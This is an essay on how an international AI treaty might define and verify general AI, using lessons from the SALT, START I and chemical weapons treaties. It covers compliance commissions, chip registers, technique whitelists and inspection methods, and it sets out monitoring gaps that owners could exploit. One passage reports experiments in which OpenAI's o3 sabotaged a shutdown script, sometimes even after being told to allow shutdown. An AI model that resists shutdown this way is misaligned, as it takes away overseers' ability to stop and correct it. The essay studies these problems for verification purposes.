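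SALT I had banned new missile silos, but in 1973 the United States noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. The Soviets replied that these were protected control posts for launching missiles from other silos. Miller, in *SALT Shakers*, credits Soviet information with resolving the matter. The State Department's account, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), adds that new American intelligence supported the explanation. The Americans closed the case in early 1977.

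The same account describes how other complaints ended.

| Complaint | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking missiles in tests | Moscow denied testing it for missile defence | The activity stopped soon afterwards |
| The Soviet Union had not finished dismantling 41 old launchers on time | Moscow admitted it before the Americans complained | It finished by June 1976 and held back new submarines until then |
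| American shelters hid Minuteman silos from satellites | Washington said they kept out the weather | The United States almost halved their size in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |
| The SS-19 was too big for a light missile | Moscow had never accepted the American definition of "heavy" | The two sides moved the question to the SALT II talks |

The commission did well when one side could explain a fact or easily change a practice. It could not supply a definition that the negotiators had failed to agree on, as the SS-19 case shows. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that negotiators should resolve problems themselves instead of leaving them "to be worked out in the SCC". SALT II nevertheless left the criteria for future heavy bombers to the commission. By September 1979 American officials were having trouble agreeing on criteria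 among themselves and had not tried to negotiate any with Moscow. An AI treaty that left the meaning of "general" to a commission would probably face the same problem.

Graybeal thought privacy helped because the two sides could discuss an ambiguous case before outsiders called it a violation. After 1981 the accusations became public. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, blames the first Reagan administration, which heavily downplayed the commission and failed to take some compliance questions to it. Many of the administration's officials came from the Committee on the Present Danger, which had campaigned against SALT II. Miller puts more weight on the Soviet refusal to discuss American concerns even in the commission's private meetings. Both explanations are plausible, and both concern political will, which procedures cannot create.

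A commission for AI would also have to work much faster, because four years is roughly the time between the release of ChatGPT and the models of late 2026. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the treaty's council can order an inspection. These deadlines would prevent a government from ignoring a complaint, but it could still give a false answer.

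### Agreed figures and the right to check them

The dispute over the SS-25 was hard to settle partly because the measurements of both it and the older missile it was compared with were in doubt. Suppose each estimate of throw-weight could be wrong by 20 percent in either direction. If the two missiles were identical, the new one could still appear to have anywhere from 33 percent less throw-weight than the old one (0.8 ÷ 1.2) to 50 percent more (1.2 ÷ 0.8). If the parties had already agreed on the older missile's figure, the possible error would fall to 20 percent either way, and better data on the new missile would reduce it further.

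The *START I Treaty* set up a shared database, and each side had to notify the other of changes through a permanent communications centre, which acknowledged each message within an hour. Inspectors checked the initial figures and later updates. After each missile test, the side that conducted it handed over tapes of the telemetry, but it could encode or withhold data in up to eleven tests a year.

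The treaty also lists the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate existing types, which settled how to classify them from then on without requiring Moscow to admit that it had broken SALT II.

START I added a category, the variant, between "the same missile" and "a new type". Under the *Agreed Statements* annexed to the treaty, a missile counted as a variant if one of its dimensions differed by more than 3 percent from that of another missile of its type, but the missile did not meet the criteria for a new type. The owner had to exhibit each variant, so a government that denied a missile was new could still have to show what had changed.

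START I also specified what would happen while the parties were still arguing. If one side built a missile with a fundamentally new kind of front section, the parties had to agree on how to count its warheads. Until they did, the missile would count as having the largest number its owner had tested on it, and neither side could have more than two such types. SALT II had no such interim rule for future bombers, so a party that wanted to leave an aircraft out benefited from delay.

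Scher and colleagues note that the parties carried out hundreds of inspections in START I's first few years. The system did not end arguments over labels, but in the case of the RS-24 nobody disputed the figures themselves, only which of them to use as the baseline. Data exchange also depends on the parties' willingness to continue. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending the data the treaty required.

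For AI, Scher and colleagues propose a similar register of chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would declare the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the limit, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction, so nobody could report a working chip as broken and keep using it.

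Models would need a baseline too. The parties could record each existing model's size, training compute and scores on agreed tests, and deposit a sealed copy so that testers could later give the old model and its supposed update the same new test. Without the copy, they might repeat the problem of the SS-13, whose tests were long over by the time its measurements mattered. But a copy of a model is far more revealing than a missile's length, since anyone who obtained it could run it. A "variant" category would also suit AI well because developers update their models often.

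### The chemical weapons rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines chemical weapons by their intended use rather than relying on a list. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. All toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, count as chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose AI.

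Both the type and the quantity of a chemical must fit its stated purpose. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, but it has no use for the nerve agent sarin. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of sarin, but not a tonne. An inspector who found sarin at the waterworks, or a tonne of it at the laboratory, could show that the stated purpose was false without proving what the owner intended.

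The convention's lists of chemicals set out what governments must declare and where inspectors look, but they don't limit the definition of a chemical weapon. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not then on any of the lists. It was already a chemical weapon under the general definition, and the member states added agents of that kind to the lists the following year. The ABM Treaty was less clear about the status of its list of components, so the Reagan administration could argue that the list was the definition.

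The weak point in the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition is its list of permitted purposes, which includes law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an opioid-based gas, and more than 120 hostages died. The treaty's members did not vote until 2021 that law enforcement excludes spraying chemicals of this kind. A broad definition can therefore cover new inventions and still leave members arguing for years about its exceptions.

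The rule also needs extensive inspection. Governments declare relevant plants, and inspectors visit them to compare records, equipment and stocks with the declared activity. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of the 97 declared plants for making chemical weapons, according to Scher and colleagues. Any member can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

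An AI treaty could cover every model with a broad range of abilities unless its owner held it for a permitted purpose and its abilities matched that purpose. The definition would not mention any training method, so it would still apply to models trained with new methods. If a government declared a model to be for logistics and testers found that it could break into computer networks, that finding would be evidence against the declaration.

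Companies routinely use a general model for a narrow job because adapting one costs less than building a specialised model, whereas no waterworks would buy sarin instead of chlorine to save money. A strict test of whether a model fits its stated purpose would therefore rule out many invoice-checking tools along with disguised military systems. A test of quantity would also be hard to apply, since copying a model costs almost nothing. Inspectors would have to look at the computing power available to run it, and would have reason to question a logistics office with enough chips to run a million copies at once.

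### A list of permitted techniques

MIRI's draft applies the same reversed default to training methods. Its "AI Technique Whitelist" names the techniques developers may use in training runs above 10²² FLOP, and any other technique is banned at that scale until the technical body adds it. The developer must submit its code, data and estimated compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors then check that the code uses only listed techniques. The technical body can approve small changes to the training procedure in advance, and it can pause a run if the model develops worrying abilities.

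A compute limit alone would treat a run that used a much more efficient new method like any other run of its size. Under the list, the developer would need permission to use the method at that scale.

Permission could take a long time. Even the earlier version, which set a 30-day deadline for reviewing a training run, did not limit extensions, though governments could appeal excessive delays. In the later version, the American or Chinese government could veto an addition to the list because its own companies were behind in that technique.

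The veto would also make it harder to remove a technique that turned out to be dangerous. The technical body's director can immediately change the compute limits, the size of permitted chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days, but the draft does not mention the list among these emergency powers. The director could cut the compute limits instead, but this would affect everyone's training runs.

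The technical body would also risk capture by the developers it regulated. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands, or tens of thousands, of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. The website quotes the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a very large computing budget. The technical body would have to hire from this small group, and many of its officials might expect to return to the companies whose methods they were judging. Its director, who decides which activities are safe enough for a carve-out, would need the council's support for a second four-year term. Any government on the council that wanted a carve-out would therefore have some influence over the director.

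Disputes over labels would continue, because a developer could present a new technique as a minor variation on a listed one, much as Moscow presented the SS-25 as a version of an older missile. The list would mainly slow the arrival of new methods. It would not separate narrow AI from general AI, because the same technique can train a model to predict how proteins fold or to plan a war.

### Broad wording or exact numbers

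Graybeal thought that clear definitions were essential but that negotiators could be too specific. If the ABM Treaty had defined testing "in an ABM mode" with numbers, he argued, the other side could have designed its tests around them. General wording left the United States free to challenge anything suspicious. The air-defence radar case supports his argument, because the Americans complained under the general wording and the activity stopped.

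He expected the same advantage from SALT II's vague rule on encoding telemetry. He was wrong, because the Americans had no agreed standard for showing that the later Soviet encoding was too much. General wording seems to work when the accused government wants to keep the treaty working, but once relations are bad, each side can read it as it likes.

A broad rule can also be exact, like the type rules that counted every missile of a given type as carrying several warheads, whether or not it did. Such a rule is hard to design around, but it also covers harmless items. Suppose there are 1,000 AI models, and 50 of them are general by any reasonable standard. A broad rule might cover all 50 along with 150 others. A narrower rule might cover only 45 models, all of them general, and miss the five whose owners had built them to fall outside it.

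If the owners of the 150 harmless models only have to file a report, the broad rule is clearly better. If the rule bans their models, they will ask for exemptions, and each exemption could let a general model through. It makes sense to use a broad line for reporting and a narrower one for prohibition, as MIRI's draft does with its two main compute limits. In a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, even the narrower line would have to be fairly broad, because any one of five missed models could defeat the treaty's purpose.

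### Verifying what chips and models do

The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website lists several ways to check how a data centre uses its chips, but each has an obvious gap.

| Method | What inspectors could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site and tamper-proof cameras | How many chips there are and whether anyone moves them | What the chips are computing |
| Measurements of power, heat and network traffic | Whether the activity looks like training | Training disguised as ordinary use |
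| Monitoring devices built into chips | How the owner is using each chip | Use of chips whose owner has disabled the device |
| Repeating declared work on other computers | Whether the declared work really happened | Work that the owner did not declare |

Large-scale training usually requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange data, whereas small groups of chips can answer users' questions separately. The draft would therefore let inspectors limit the speed of connections between chips, which would hamper training but allow most ordinary use. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

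Much of this technology is unfinished. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that monitoring devices able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. In 2025 they knew of no significant progress, so they proposed starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access. They are more confident about finding the data centers, because sites with more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide and intelligence agencies could, they think, probably find sites a tenth that size.

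Monitoring chips can reveal a large training run, but it can't show whether the resulting model is narrow or general. Inspectors have to test the model to find out, and the result depends heavily on the instructions and tools they use. A model may also fail to cooperate in ways that a missile cannot. Dodge and Hochberg cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. The setting was artificial, and the experiments did not measure whether a model would hide its abilities, but they suggest that testers should not assume a model will follow their instructions.

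Surprise inspections would be less useful for AI than they are for missiles. Under the same draft, a government would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. That is too little time to remove a missile silo, but an administrator can delete a model or replace it with a weaker one in minutes. Employees might be a better source, since they are there all year and know what a system does. The draft would offer them asylum and cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation.

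Military systems also raise the problem of secrecy. In the earlier MIRI draft, the agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. In the later one, the technical body would share it with the American and Chinese governments so that each could make its own checks. Sharing would give the two governments more confidence in each other's compliance. But if the Chinese army trained a planning model above 10²² FLOP under the later draft, it would have to let foreign inspectors examine its code and training data, and Washington would receive information about the run. The earlier draft would adjust its checks to a site's importance for national security, which could leave military data centres with the weakest checks.

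Inspectors can sometimes answer one question without learning much else, as they did when they measured neutrons from a closed missile canister, so Dodge and Hochberg go too far when they conclude that secret, proprietary models make effective verification impossible. For AI, inspectors could bring sealed test questions to the owner's site and leave with only the scores. They would then know what the tested model could do, but the owner might have substituted a weaker one. To confirm that the army was using the model they had tested, inspectors could compare digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a model's parameters. They would have to connect their equipment to a rival's secret military network to take the fingerprint of the model in use.
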